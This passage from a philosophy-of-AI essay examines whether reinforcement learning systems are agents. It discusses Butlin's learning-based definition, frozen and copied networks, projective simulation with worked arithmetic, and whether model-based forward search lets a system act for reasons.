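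The program opens the door because of what that leads to, and Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental. He proposes that something is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and must serve to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. Q-learning is one such process. Another is Monte Carlo control, in which the program averages the total reward that followed each action in each situation, without recording where the action led.

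Butlin's definition excludes the lever program used earlier to introduce reinforcement learning. Pulling a lever doesn't change the situation the program will face next, which is why its formula is the temporal-difference error without the middle term. Butlin says that programs for problems of this type are not generally agents. The defender in Räz's arrow game seems to fall outside the definition for the same reason if its moves don't affect which arrow comes next, though the same model would meet the definition in a maze.

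This seems too strict if the question is whether a system has control of its own, since the defender acquires its responses in much the same way in both places. It makes more sense if the question is whether the system has a goal, because the program's steps in the maze all lead to the target.

### Frozen weights

Engineers often train a system until it performs well and then fix its weights, so it stops learning. Butlin argues that such a system is still an agent, contrary to the view that it loses its agency when it loses the capacity to learn. For him, whether a move counts as an action depends on what caused it. A frozen DQN still makes its moves because of a learning process that was sensitive to their consequences, so the moves are still actions. By the same reasoning, an untrained system isn't an agent yet and gradually becomes one as learning explains more of what it does.

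This agrees with how people think about themselves. Someone who loses the ability to form new memories can still make tea on purpose, using what she learned before. But a frozen program cannot adapt. If somebody empties the back room, it will keep opening the door for nothing. Räz's requirement that the mechanism be able to change would count against the program, although he also says that the mechanism is the agent's own because of how the agent acquired it.

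In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise researchers' tendency to treat learning as a search for the solution to a task, after which learning can stop. For example, a program plays a huge number of games of backgammon or Go until it has the knowledge it needs. This view makes freezing seem natural, and standard mathematical models encourage it because they guarantee that a best fixed policy exists. Abel and colleagues want researchers to also study learning as adaptation, in which agents keep improving and may never reach an optimal policy.

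Their paper is about the aims of a research field, and they don't argue that a frozen system isn't an agent. They also leave open how to measure progress when there is no solution to compare it with. Continuing to adapt can also limit performance. In the arrow game, programs that forgot faster recovered sooner after the reversal, but their best performance was worse.

Still, the criticism helps to separate two reasons for caring about learning. Past learning explains where a system's control came from, while continued learning keeps its behaviour suited to a changing world. A frozen system has only past learning. Butlin's definition requires only past learning, so a system can satisfy it and still be as inflexible as the wasp in the popular story.

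### Copies that never learned

Suppose engineers record what a trained DQN does on millions of screens and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. Butlin denies that the second network is an agent, even if it behaves identically. It learned to match the recorded move on each screen, whatever the move led to. The consequences of moves explain the second network's behaviour only indirectly, because they helped determine which moves were recorded.

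Philosophers discuss a more extreme duplicate called Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical replica of a living adult. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the common intuition that the replica's mental states would be about things, just as the original person's are. The intuition counts against theories like Dretske's, on which mental states need a history to be about anything. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

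Dennett mocks this kind of reasoning in *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, where he coins the term "origin chauvinism" for the view that origin alone makes a mysterious difference between otherwise indistinguishable things. He says a perfect imitation of a wine is as good as the real one. Someone who thinks history matters can answer that the difference isn't mysterious. The same events trigger the movements of Swampman and the original, but their structuring causes are different. Years of experience explain why the original reaches for a cup when thirsty, while only luck explains why Swampman does.

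The explanations do differ, but it is unclear why agency should depend on that difference. It does not affect what either of them will do next, or how either would respond if the cup were empty.

An ordinary copied file is a harder case for Butlin's view. If an engineer copies DQN's weights to a second computer, the second machine has learned nothing itself, but it would be strange to say that only the first is an agent when both run the same program. If the copy inherits its status because its weights came from the right kind of learning, there is some reason to say that the network trained on recordings inherits it too, since its behaviour also came from DQN's learning. Butlin could reply that the file copy preserves the learned mechanism, while the other network only reproduces its results. That reply would mean that a system can inherit agency without ever having interacted with anything,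 which is hard to reconcile with Räz's claim that each agent has to acquire its own control.

*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?*, a 1993 reply to Dretske, takes a middle position. It distinguishes acquiring a state that represents something from having a state that comes to represent something. Engineers could load a machine with states that are not yet representations but will predictably become representations. A copy might then start without agency and gain it through use, even if its weights never changed.

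### Innate skills

Animals do many things without having learned to do them. Haas describes Pavlovian responses, such as inflexibly licking water, as probably products of a long evolutionary history, and says the animal doesn't appear to control them at all. This fits the learning view well. On that view, an animal with such responses can still be an agent. Butlin points out that not everything an agent does is an action, so a bird that blinks by reflex can still act when it pecks at red pellets.

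It is harder to deny that more complicated innate skills involve action. If the digger wasp's routine is innate, the learning view implies that she is not acting when she carries it out. Yet each step makes the next possible, and evolution presumably preserved the routine because of its result.

Dennett's objection therefore applies to Butlin's theory as well as Dretske's. Natural selection doesn't record which situation each movement leads to, but neither does Monte Carlo control, which Butlin accepts. Both keep patterns of behaviour that do well over a whole episode, which for selection is a lifetime. The main remaining difference is that selection changes a population over generations, while learning changes one individual. Räz can reply that this difference is what matters, because the wasp inherited her control rather than acquiring it. But this reply assumes an individual can't own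 what it inherits, which is the point in dispute.

### Learning without comparing outcomes

Learning does give an agent control that nobody programmed case by case. The designers of the program in the hall did not have to decide that opening the door was better than pressing the button, or even know what was behind the door.

But a system can learn without considering what its alternatives would lead to, as the lever program did. The program in the hall doesn't consider this either. Butlin acknowledges that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning about which output to produce. He argues that agency therefore shouldn't be defined by reasoning in the moment, because such a definition would miss the difference between the two systems.

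Some systems combine learning with deliberation. R-Max, a program that Butlin describes, learns what each action leads to and how much reward to expect, and stores this in tables. It uses them to calculate the results of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first action of the best one. In the hall, a program like this could work out that opening the door and pulling the lever is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and compare that with 2 for the button. If it learned that the back room was empty, it could change its choice the next time it was in the hall, without opening the door again.

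Although the route planner with the factory-installed map deliberates, it isn't an agent in Butlin's theory, because it has learned nothing. DQN is an agent in this theory, though it hardly deliberates.

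## Projective simulation: choosing by replaying and recombining memory

R-Max learns and deliberates, but it deliberates by calculating the results of every short sequence of actions. Briegel and De las Cuevas (2011), two physicists at Innsbruck, propose a much simpler way to combine learning and deliberation. In their model, projective simulation, the program's memory changes as it learns, and the program selects an action by a random walk through that memory. *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* describes the walk as a simulation that lets the program project itself into possible situations before it acts. If they are right, a program with this kind of memory can deliberate without stored statements or a planning procedure.

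### Recalling without moving

Briegel and De las Cuevas start their argument from simple animals such as the sea slug *Aplysia*. A stimulus runs through a circuit of the slug's nerve cells and produces a movement. Learning changes the circuit, but each new stimulus still runs straight through it. In their view, this can't explain an animal that seems to think for a while before it decides what to do. Such an animal must be able to recall an experience without immediately moving, so it needs a memory that doesn't directly drive its muscles and is therefore, by definition, not part of a reflex circuit.

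This condition seems necessary, since an animal that moved whenever it remembered something could never reject an option. It isn't sufficient, though, because someone who daydreams about last summer recalls it without moving or deciding anything. The recall also has to be about something the agent could do and affect what the agent does.

The model's memory is a network of clips, which are short fragments of remembered or invented perception and action. The simplest clips hold a single input, called a percept, or a single action. An input activates the matching clip, which then activates one of the clips it is connected to. The choice is random, but stronger connections are more likely to be followed. This random walk continues until it reaches a clip for an action. The program carries out the action and, if a reward follows, strengthens the connections that the walk used. Briegel and De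 las Cuevas call this memory episodic, a term from psychology, though they point out that their clips don't record when anything happened.

### The invasion game by hand

Their test case, the invasion game, is the arrow game that Räz later used. Both players start at the same door in a row of doors. The attacker shows an arrow, disappears, and reappears at the next door to the left or right, and the defender has to get there first.

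For each arrow, the defender's memory contains one percept clip with connections to two action clips, "go left" and "go right". Each connection has a weight *h*, and the weights determine the probability of action *a* after percept *s*:

*p*(*a*|*s*) = *h*(*s*, *a*) / Σ *h*(*s*, *a*′)

The sum runs over all the actions available, so the probability of an action is its share of the total weight. After each move, the program updates every weight:

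new *h* = *h* − γ(*h* − 1) + λ

Here λ is the reward, which the program adds only to the connection it has just used. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the rate of forgetting. (It is unrelated to the discount factor in Q-learning, which has the same symbol.)

All weights start at 1, so when the defender first sees a left arrow it goes left with probability 1/2. Suppose it goes left, blocks the attacker and receives a reward of 1. If γ is 0, the weights are now 2 for left and 1 for right, and the next time it sees that arrow it goes left with probability 2/3. A second reward makes this 3/4, and a ninth makes it 10/11. Without forgetting, a wrong move leaves the weights unchanged, so the program learns only from its successes.

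The weights are running totals, not estimates of reward like the numbers in the lever program, so an action that earns a small reward but happens often can build up a lead over a better action that the program has rarely tried. Briegel and De las Cuevas also mention an alternative rule that halves the distance between a probability and its maximum or minimum, much as the lever program does with its numbers. They found that the program learns and adapts much faster with this rule.

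Forgetting moves every weight back towards 1. When γ is 1/10, a weight of 2 that receives no reward falls to 1.9 and then to 1.81. Briegel and De las Cuevas simulated 1,000 defenders at several rates of forgetting, with the arrows reversed at round 250. Without forgetting, the average success rate approached 100% before the reversal. Forgetting lowers this limit to about 96% when γ is 1/50 and about 83% when γ is 1/10, according to their approximate formula for two arrows shown in turn.

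Forgetful programs recover sooner because their weights stay small. Suppose a program that never forgets has reached weights of 100 for left and 1 for right when the arrow's meaning changes. Right is now correct, but at first the program goes right only once in 101 tries, and nothing reduces the weight for left. It needs 99 successes to get back to even odds. With γ at 1/10, the weight for left would never have grown so large, and it would lose a tenth of its excess over 1 in every round. The best rate of forgetting therefore depends on how often the world changes, as the best degree of commitment did in Tileworld, and in both cases a designer sets it.

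### A second draw

In the version described so far, the program carries out whichever action the walk reaches first. In a more elaborate version, each connection also has a tag that records whether it brought a reward the last time the program used it. Briegel and De las Cuevas call these emotion tags and draw them as smiling or frowning faces. If the walk reaches an action through a connection with a smiling tag, the program carries out that action; otherwise, the walk starts again from the percept. The reflection time *R* is the maximum number of walks, and the program has to carry out whichever action the last one reaches.

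Take the defender with weights of 2 and 1, whose move to the left now has a smiling tag. With one walk it succeeds with probability 2/3. With *R* = 2 it fails only if it draws "go right" twice, which has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so it succeeds with probability 8/9. In general, if *p* is the probability that one walk reaches the rewarded action, the probability of success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*R*</sup>

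The formula holds only once the rewarded action has its smiling tag. At the start no connection has one, so the program always rejects its first draw. Its second draw is correct half the time, while the formula would give three quarters.

In the simulations, defenders with *R* = 2 learned faster than defenders with *R* = 1. Reflection also raises the maximum success rate. By the formula, a program that would block 83% of attacks with one walk blocks about 97% with two, so it can forget quickly and still do well. Briegel and De las Cuevas compared reflection with experience replay, a method in which a program repeatedly feeds stored experiences to its learning rule. Replay sped up learning about as much, but it does so by changing the program's weights, while reflection affects only the current choice.

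### Association and invention

Räz noted that a defender that treats every new colour of arrow as a new symbol may never learn anything. Briegel and De las Cuevas deal with this by connecting percept clips that have the same shape. Suppose the defender has mastered red arrows and sees a blue one for the first time. The blue arrow's clip has a connection of weight 1 to each of the two actions and a connection of weight *K* to the clip for the red arrow of the same shape. If *K* is also 1, a third of the walks pass through the red clip. If those walks end in the correct move nine times in ten, the defender already blocks about 63% of attacks (2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 9/10), compared with 50% if it guessed.

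A large *K* speeds up this transfer, but the walk can then jump back and forth between the red and blue clips for a long time before it reaches an action. When Briegel and De las Cuevas gave the defender a deadline of two steps, programs with a large *K* ended up doing much worse, because they often arrived at the right door too late. The researchers call such a program "busy with itself". The delivery robot had the same problem, and no form of deliberation seems able to avoid it.

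The program can also create clips. In a two-dimensional version of the game, the defender has learned to move left, right, up and down. The attacker then starts moving diagonally, up and to the right. The defender earns a reward of 1 for moving either up or right and would earn 4 for doing both at once, but it does not yet have a clip for the diagonal move. It soon learns to go up half the time and right half the time. When the weights of the connections to both action clips pass a threshold, the program merges the clips into a new one that runs both motors together. The connection to the new clip gets the sum of the two weights. If they are 10 each, it starts at 20, and the program tries the diagonal almost half the time. The larger reward then strengthens the connection further.

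Briegel and De las Cuevas call the content of such clips fictitious experience, because it represents something that never happened to the program. The term also covers real fragments that the walk assembles in a new order. The name suggests more foresight than the program has. Before its first diagonal move, nothing in its memory represents the attacker being blocked at the corner or a reward of 4. The program merges the moves because each has worked separately, and it finds out whether the combination works by trying it. This approach is sensible for motors but would be a bad way to combine medicines, since two that each help a patient can be dangerous together.

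### How creative is the diagonal move?

Briegel (2011), in *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, makes more of this ability. He thinks the sea slug is tied to its present stimuli, and an animal that merely replays its memories is tied to its past, since it will repeat old patterns. Random variation loosens that tie, because fictitious clips lead to real actions in the same way as clips of real events. He describes such an agent as always "ahead of itself". (He also uses the model to argue that physical law leaves room for freedom, as does *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*.)

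Briegel answers the objection that a random program is no more creative than a fixed one by arguing that it matters where the randomness enters. A random change to a computer circuit may turn its output into nonsense, but a random variation of a clip stays close to something that has already worked, so the result is still a meaningful action. This answer is good but limited, and the diagonal move illustrates it well.

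But the move is new only to the program. Its designers had defined the possible actions as all nine combinations of three settings for each of two motors, including the diagonal. They also wrote the rule that permits merging "right" with "up" and forbids merging "right" with "left". Briegel accepts that such rules determine what is conceivable for the agent. The program can therefore find a useful move that nobody told it to make, but only among actions its designers defined, so the weaker form of Lovelace's objection remains unanswered.

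### Is the walk deliberation?

*How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables* presents projective simulation as a concrete example of a deliberating agent. According to the paper, the agents make their own decisions because they are flexible and their designers have not fixed which action they take in which circumstances. The agents do have this flexibility, but so does the lever program, which considers nothing before it acts. The flexibility comes from the model's learning, but whether the model deliberates depends on what happens between percept and action.

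In the simplest version of the invasion game, the percept clip activates one action clip and the program carries out that action. Briegel and De las Cuevas stress the difference between simulated and real actions, but it has no effect here because every simulated action immediately becomes real. The program considers no alternatives and cannot reject an action, so it is a reflex agent with probabilistic reflexes. *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments* (2025) describes projective simulation in this form, as a tabular method with one layer of percept clips and one layer of action clips. A tabular method stores a separate number for each pair of situation and action.

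Reflection lets the program deliberate in a minimal sense. With *R* = 2, it can call up "go right", find that this failed last time, and not do it. It has then considered a possible action before acting, and the result has affected what it does. But it consults only a memory of reward, and doesn't predict where the attacker will go or what the next situation will be.

In the hall with the button and the door, the button gives a reward immediately and gets a smiling tag. The door gets a frowning tag, although the lever behind it gives a reward of 10. Reflecting on these tags steers the program away from the door, so it does worse the more it reflects. If the two connections have equal weights, it opens the door half the time with one walk, a quarter of the time with two and an eighth of the time with three.

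A later version of the model corrects the weights for such delays. LeMaitre, Krumm and Briegel (2024) explain in *Multi-Excitation Projective Simulation with a Many-Body Physics-Inspired Inductive Bias* that every connection the program uses keeps a "glow", which fades by a fraction η at each later step, and that each reward strengthens connections in proportion to their glow. If η is 0.1 and the program opens the door and then pulls the lever, the lever's connection gains 10 and the door's gains 9. This raises the door's weight from 1 to 10 in a single round, whereas the Q-learning program learned nothing about the door in its first round. But the weight still records only that reward followed the door, so this is model-free control.

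Briegel and De las Cuevas acknowledge in a note that the whole simulation could be summarised as a rule for updating the program's policy. For example, a defender with *p* = 2/3 and two walks blocks exactly as often as one with *p* = 8/9 and a single walk. Success at the game is therefore no evidence that the program deliberates. The equivalence doesn't refute that claim either, because deliberation depends on how the probabilities are produced, and an observer could summarise a chess program's choices in the same way.

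In the original paper's extensions, association lets the program use a similar case, and merging gives it new options. Neither lets it predict what an option would lead to. To do that, the walk would have to go from an action to the percept that usually follows, and from there to another action. The general definition allows this because a clip may be a sequence of percepts and actions, but in the worked examples each clip has only one item, and the walk ends as soon as it produces an action.

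### A taxonomy built on projection

Homeyer and Lini, in *Projective Simulation and the Taxonomy of Agency*, nevertheless use the model to classify agents in general. They propose sorting agents by their capacity for projection, which depends on internal structure and shows in flexible behaviour. They argue that two common approaches are inadequate. A behaviourist compares agents by what they do, and so can't distinguish an agent that succeeds by luck from one that succeeds by processing its inputs. A materialist looks only at the agent's internal physical structure and leaves out the environment, although projection is about what the environment might do.

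This gives them three levels. Standard AI systems that don't project are at the bottom. The projective simulation agent is above them because it takes account of events that have not yet happened. Humans are higher still because they can also simulate each other, which the projective simulation agent can't do. For example, a woman in a difficult situation can ask herself what her friend Bob would do and act on the answer.

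Classifying agents by an internal process is attractive, and it avoids having to decide first whether an agent is natural or artificial. Homeyer and Lini's placement of the examples is less convincing. Russell and Norvig's goal-based taxi, which their own account of AI designs covers, predicts where each turning would lead, so it projects further than the defender in the invasion game. A chess program also predicts its opponent's moves, which is at least a narrow version of asking about Bob. And since the simplest defender doesn't project at all, different versions of projective simulation belong on different levels. The taxonomy would work better as a list of what a system can simulate (its own past actions, their consequences, other agents) than as a ranking with one model at each level.

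### How well it performs

Briegel and De las Cuevas found that the time a defender needs to learn grows in proportion to the number of percepts and the number of actions, as it does for Q-learning. They expected methods based on Q-learning to be better at problems that need long-term planning, and their own model to be better in situations that need a creative response. In *Projective simulation with generalization* (2017), Melnikov, Makmal and colleagues, including Briegel, report that the model performs well on standard reinforcement learning problems. They also add a mechanism for generalising, since in some environments an agent that can't generalise can't learn at all. Other researchers have built on the model, and *Skill Learning by Autonomous Robotic Playing Using Active Learning* describes a robot that uses it to choose behaviours.

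*On the convergence of projective-simulation–based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* studies the model mathematically. A learning program converges when its choices eventually settle, ideally on the best policy. Convergence, like the benchmark results, concerns which policy the program arrives at. Q-learning also converges under suitable conditions, using only a table, so a good result of either kind can't show that the walk through memory is deliberation.

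Recent users often give a different reason for choosing the model, which is that people can understand how it works. *Emergence of Longitudinal Queues in Group Navigation* (2026) uses it to simulate individuals moving in groups and cites its clear and transparent structure. A researcher can follow the walk from clip to clip and see which connections produced a decision, much as an engineer can inspect a robot's explicit beliefs and plans.

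### Several thoughts at once

In the original model's single walk, only one clip is active at a time, so one clip has to represent a whole combination of considerations. For example, someone deciding whether to eat out may consider that she is hungry, has more than 100 dollars, has no time to cook and lives near a good restaurant. LeMaitre and colleagues address this limitation by allowing several clips to be active together, with connections that lead from one set of clips to another.

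Letting every set of clips lead to every other would require many weights. The restaurant example has eight clips (hungry or full, rich or poor, and so on) and would need 255 × 255 = 65,025 weights. LeMaitre and colleagues therefore let only a few active clips interact in each step, an idea they take from physics.

They tested this in an invasion game in which the attacker shows three digits. The correct door depends on whether the sum of the first two is odd or even, and the third is a distraction. They compared programs that could consider one, two or three digits at a time, which had 60, 600 and 2,000 weights respectively, running 50 of each kind for 10,000 rounds. The one-digit program never solved the game, and the two-digit program learned fastest. The three-digit program, which is equivalent to standard projective simulation, learned more slowly and did slightly worse than an ordinary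 Q-learning table. So the gain came from ignoring the distraction, and the designers had chosen how many digits each program could combine.

LeMaitre and colleagues say that their program is not a reflex agent, because a decision can take several steps through several layers of clips, and at each step it could have gone to other clips. In another of their environments, for instance, the program diagnoses a broken computer by moving from the symptoms to a possible cause and then to a repair. The number of steps can't be what matters, since a thermostat with a chain of four switches is still a thermostat. A better argument is that the intermediate step is a hypothesis about the cause, which lets the program treat different symptoms alike when they have the same source. But this hypothesis is about the computer's present state and doesn't predict what the repair will do.

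Briegel and De las Cuevas had already proposed a quantum version of projective simulation, in which different routes through memory can reinforce or cancel each other. They hoped this would make searching memory much faster, but an agent that searched the same clips faster could still predict only what those clips represent. *Interpreting Quantum Learning Models via Stochastic Processes* (2026) interprets quantum learning models as generalised forms of projective simulation. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026), a review, classes projective simulation as related to reinforcement learning rather than as a form of it.

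### A version that predicts

In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2025) describe a program that uses a model of its environment to predict what it will observe. They note that researchers had mostly used projective simulation without such a model. For each clip and each action, the program stores weighted connections to the clips that might come next, and each clip implies a particular observation. The program strengthens connections that lead to a run of correct predictions, so it can learn how its environment works without external reward.

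One test by Pazem and colleagues simulates an animal in front of a door with a lever. When a light comes on, pressing the lever at once returns the animal to where it started, but waiting one step before pressing gets it food. The light looks the same at both moments, so the program needs two clips for the same observation, one for "the light has just come on" and one for "I have already waited". The researchers trained 100 programs for 4,000 episodes of 80 steps. The programs that formed an accurate model then chose the best actions. Some of the programs that pursued the food from the start never formed such a model, while a period of aimless exploration made learning more reliable.

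The program gives each action a score called expected free energy, which is lower when the action is likely to lead to something the program prefers, and also when its outcome is uncertain. When pursuing a goal, the program favours actions with low scores. Food is two steps away when the light comes on, so the program first spreads its preference for food backwards through the model. This lowers the score of only the final lever press if the program looks one step ahead, and of waiting as well if it looks two steps ahead.

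Unlike the defender in the invasion game, this program has model-based control. Given a different target, it can work out a new policy from its model without further experience. Yet Pazem and colleagues say that their agents don't simulate possible future scenarios and are "stuck in time", because they calculate their preferences in one go and never step through an imagined sequence of events. This version of projective simulation has the most foresight, but it gets that foresight by computing a course of action from a model of the world. Briegel and De las Cuevas had contrasted such planning with their random hopping between clips, and they saw the absence of such computation as a distinctive feature of projective simulation.

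## Choosing by forward search through a model of the world

The predictive version of projective simulation uses a model of its environment to decide what to do. This counts as deliberation on a view common in both AI and philosophy, which holds that a system deliberates if it predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses on that basis. The usual method is forward search, in which a system such as R-Max works through the predicted consequences of several actions before carrying one out.

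### Popperian creatures

Dennett (1994) makes an evolutionary case for such a mind in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, placing organisms on the floors of an imaginary tower. The ground floor holds Darwinian creatures, which natural selection tests as whole organisms. On the next floor, Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out one action after another and repeat whatever brings a reward. The lever program would belong here. An early mistake may kill a Skinnerian creature. Popperian creatures reduce this risk by weeding out bad options internally before they act. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this improvement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".

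Weeding out actions helps only if the internal test usually favours those that would do well in the world. Dennett concludes that a Popperian creature needs an "inner environment" with a lot of information about the outer one. He warns against picturing this as a miniature copy, since a little stove in the head would have to be hot enough to burn a little finger. The creature needs the information that touching the stove leads to a burn. A theory of its mind also has to explain how the creature acquires and maintains this information, and how the information leads it to reject touching the stove.

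Dennett contrasts this with animals that rely on special-purpose routines. Beavers hate the sound of running water, and when the researcher Wilsson played recordings of it, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud. This is good evidence that the beavers weren't thinking about the dam, even though building one takes months and looks like planning. It doesn't settle whether they predict anything, because an animal that wants quiet could reasonably choose to cover a loudspeaker with mud.

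In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) calls his creatures caricatures and describes some intermediate cases. He suggests that in a rudimentary Popperian creature, each option immediately arouses a good or bad feeling, a sort of "smell", and the creature ranks its options by these feelings. The smiling and frowning tags in projective simulation work much like this.

### When the food goes bad

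Suppose an animal or a program comes to a fork where the left path leads to berries and the right path to bread. Over many visits it has learned that going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 6, so it goes left. Then, somewhere else, it eats berries from the same batch and finds that they have spoiled, so eating them is now worth −5.

| | Model-free chooser | Model-based chooser |
|---|---|---|
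| Stored before the bad meal | Left 10, right 6 | Left leads to berries, right leads to bread; berries 10, bread 6 |
| Stored after the bad meal | Left 10, right 6 | Left leads to berries, right leads to bread; berries −5, bread 6 |
| Next choice | Left | Right |

The model-free chooser stores only a number for going left, and nothing about berries. Since it wasn't going left when it had the bad meal, the number stays at 10. It has to go left and eat more bad berries before it switches, and the number of visits this takes depends on how fast it learns. If it moves its estimate halfway towards each result, one visit lowers the value of left to 2.5 and it switches. If it moves the estimate only a tenth of the way, the value falls to 8.5, then 7.15, then 5.94, so it makes three bad visits before switching.

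The model-based chooser looks up where each path leads and what it would find there. It gets −5 for left and 6 for right, so it switches to the right path without another visit. The same method works when outcomes are uncertain. If the left path led to the berries only four times in five and otherwise to bread, going left would be worth 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 6 = −2.8.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung calls the second kind of control goal-directed and the first habitual. He defines goal-directed control as requiring separate representations of how valuable outcomes are and of which actions lead to them. The separation matters as much as the prediction, because a model that contained only "going left brings a reward of 10" would predict something, but the bad meal elsewhere wouldn't change that prediction. Psychologists use changes like the spoiled berries to test which kind of control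 an animal or a person is using.

Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, describe reinforcement learning in general as maximising expected reward in light of a predictive world model. But Q-learning has no world model in the sense used here, because its stored values predict only rewards.

Even the model-based chooser can choose badly if its information is wrong. If somebody replaces the bread with something worse while it is away, it will still take the right path and be disappointed. A quick switch also doesn't prove that an animal has a model. One of Dennett's intermediate cases is the rat that learns to avoid a food after a single bad experience, which psychologists call the Garcia effect. He thinks the rat has a crude substitute for a model, and that experimenters can easily trick the rat because this substitute depends on smell.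 Such a rat might still run down the left path and refuse the berries only when it smelled them.

### How far to look ahead

The fork requires only two predictions, but the number grows quickly with each further step. If every situation offers three actions, there are 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 ways to take ten steps. In chess, if there are 35 possible moves at each turn, there are about 1.5 million ways for each player to make two moves.

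Programs therefore usually search a limited distance and use a stored value for the situation where the search stops. This makes most real systems part model-based and part model-free. Suppose the berries are two steps down the left path and the program looks only one step ahead. It predicts that going left leads into a passage, looks up the passage's stored value of 10, and goes left. It still gets the spoiled berries, because a search can correct old values only within the distance it covers.

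An agent can also save effort by searching in larger steps. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* mentions "options", which are bundles of small actions that a simulation can treat as one. For example, getting a drink can be a single step even though it involves many choices about how to move the arm.

The system also has to decide whether to search at all. Sripada's 2026 slides, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, list a family of theories that treat deliberation as a sequence of mental actions. In these theories, each further step of thought uses resources, as a bodily action does, and may lead to a better decision.

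Suppose the chooser at the fork can stop to recall whether it has heard anything about the berries, but the time this takes lowers its score by 1 point. If there is a one in five chance that the berries have spoiled, going left without thinking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7 on average. If it thinks first, it can go right whenever the berries are bad, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, or 8.2 after subtracting the point for time, so it should think. If the chance is only one in a hundred, thinking improves the average by 0.11, which is less than the point it loses, so acting from habit is better.

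This makes Bratman's worry about the resources deliberation uses more precise but doesn't remove it, because calculating the value of thinking takes time too. In practice, a system needs a quick estimate of when thinking tends to be worthwhile, and that estimate is itself a stored value. So even a thorough deliberator seems to need something like a habit to start its deliberation.

### Planning before the choice arises

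A system can also use its model when it isn't facing a choice. MuZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a model of a game and searches through it before each move. Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed around 1990, uses its model between moves. It simulates taking an action and updates the action's stored value as if the result had been real. When it has to act, it normally takes the action with the highest stored value. Dreamer, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, does something similar with neural networks. It trains a policy on long simulated sequences of events, and the policy then produces each action without comparing possible futures.

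A program like Dyna would sometimes avoid the spoiled berries. Suppose its model keeps foods separate from their values, and it has just had the bad meal. If it reaches the fork at once, it goes left, because the stored value of going left is still 10. But if it has time for three simulated visits, each of which moves that value a tenth of the way towards −5, the value drops to 5.94 and the program goes right. Replaying old experiences, as in the method that Briegel and De las Cuevas compared with reflection, would not help, because the berries are good in all its memories of the left path.

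There is a fair case for calling this deliberation, because the program evaluated going left before it moved, and this affected what it did. People also deliberate in advance. A driver may decide on Sunday to take the ring road the next day if the bridge is closed. On Monday she sees the sign and turns off without further thought, but she deliberated the day before. Unlike Russell and Norvig's reflex taxi, whose designer did the thinking in advance, Dyna does its own advance work.

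However, the driver compared taking the ring road with waiting at the bridge. Dyna's simulated visits change one value at a time, and the program compares left with right only when it picks the larger value. Dreamer's training is even less like the driver's decision and more like practice, because it covers a huge number of imagined situations, most of which will never occur.

If Dyna and Dreamer deliberate, they do so while simulating. Once engineers freeze a policy that Dreamer has trained, its choices are like reflexes shaped by earlier simulation. Like a frozen DQN, the policy can't adapt if the food spoils later.

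MuZero doesn't rely only on planning at the moment of choice either, because it uses the results of its searches to train the network that proposes promising moves. If an engineer turned off the search and always played the network's top suggestion, many of the moves would probably be the same. Researchers have also found signs of planning inside networks that have no separate model of the world, so we can't always tell from a system's design whether it plans.

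MuZero's model is also unusual in being trained to predict rewards, final results and good moves, but not what the board or screen would look like. At the fork, such a model might predict a reward of 10 for going left without representing berries. A bad meal elsewhere might then have no effect on the prediction, however many steps ahead the program searched.

### Butlin's argument that forward search gives a system reasons

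Philosophers often distinguish acting for a reason from merely behaving. Here, a reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, as rain counts in favour of taking an umbrella. Butlin's theory of minimal agency did not require agents to act for reasons. But in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that artificial systems that use models for forward search are capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

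Dung quotes the central step of the argument, which one can set out as follows:

1. A model-based system represents which situations follow from which actions, and how probable they are.
2. It also represents the value of those situations.
3. It uses both to choose what to do.
4. Given the system's goals, facts about what an action leads to can count in favour of that action.
5. The system therefore represents facts that count in favour of its actions and acts on the basis of them, so it acts for reasons.

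At the fork, the model-based chooser represents that the right path leads to bread and the left path to bad berries. These facts favour going right, and it goes right because of them. If it learned that the bread had also spoiled, it would reconsider. The model-free chooser has only a number for each path. Those numbers result from past meals, but the program stores nothing about those meals that it could use now.

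*Do Robots Act for Reasons?* distinguishes reasons why someone behaves as she does from reasons for which she acts. If someone misses a lecture because she overslept, oversleeping is a reason why she was absent but not a reason for which she acted. It would be a reason for which she acted if she went to see her doctor because she kept oversleeping. A robot's programming and surroundings provide reasons why it behaves as it does. Butlin's claim requires a reason for which the program acts, and forward search makes the claim plausible because the program calculates with the fact about the berries. The program's wiring also explains its choice, but the program doesn't calculate with facts about its wiring.

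A defender of model-free systems could reply, correctly it seems, that the information that going right has brought a reward of about 6 also favours going right. If so, a model-free system acts for a reason too, but always for the same general kind of reason, that an action has brought high reward. It can't respond to the particular facts that made the action rewarding. Butlin's argument then better supports the claim that systems differ in the range of reasons they can respond to than the claim that only some systems act for reasons at all.

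### Does a reason have to be recognised as a reason?

Dung thinks the argument establishes less than Butlin claims. In Dung's account, agency varies along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality (the ability to act for reasons). An agent that chooses by predicted outcomes is highly goal-directed, but Dung denies that this is enough for intentionality.

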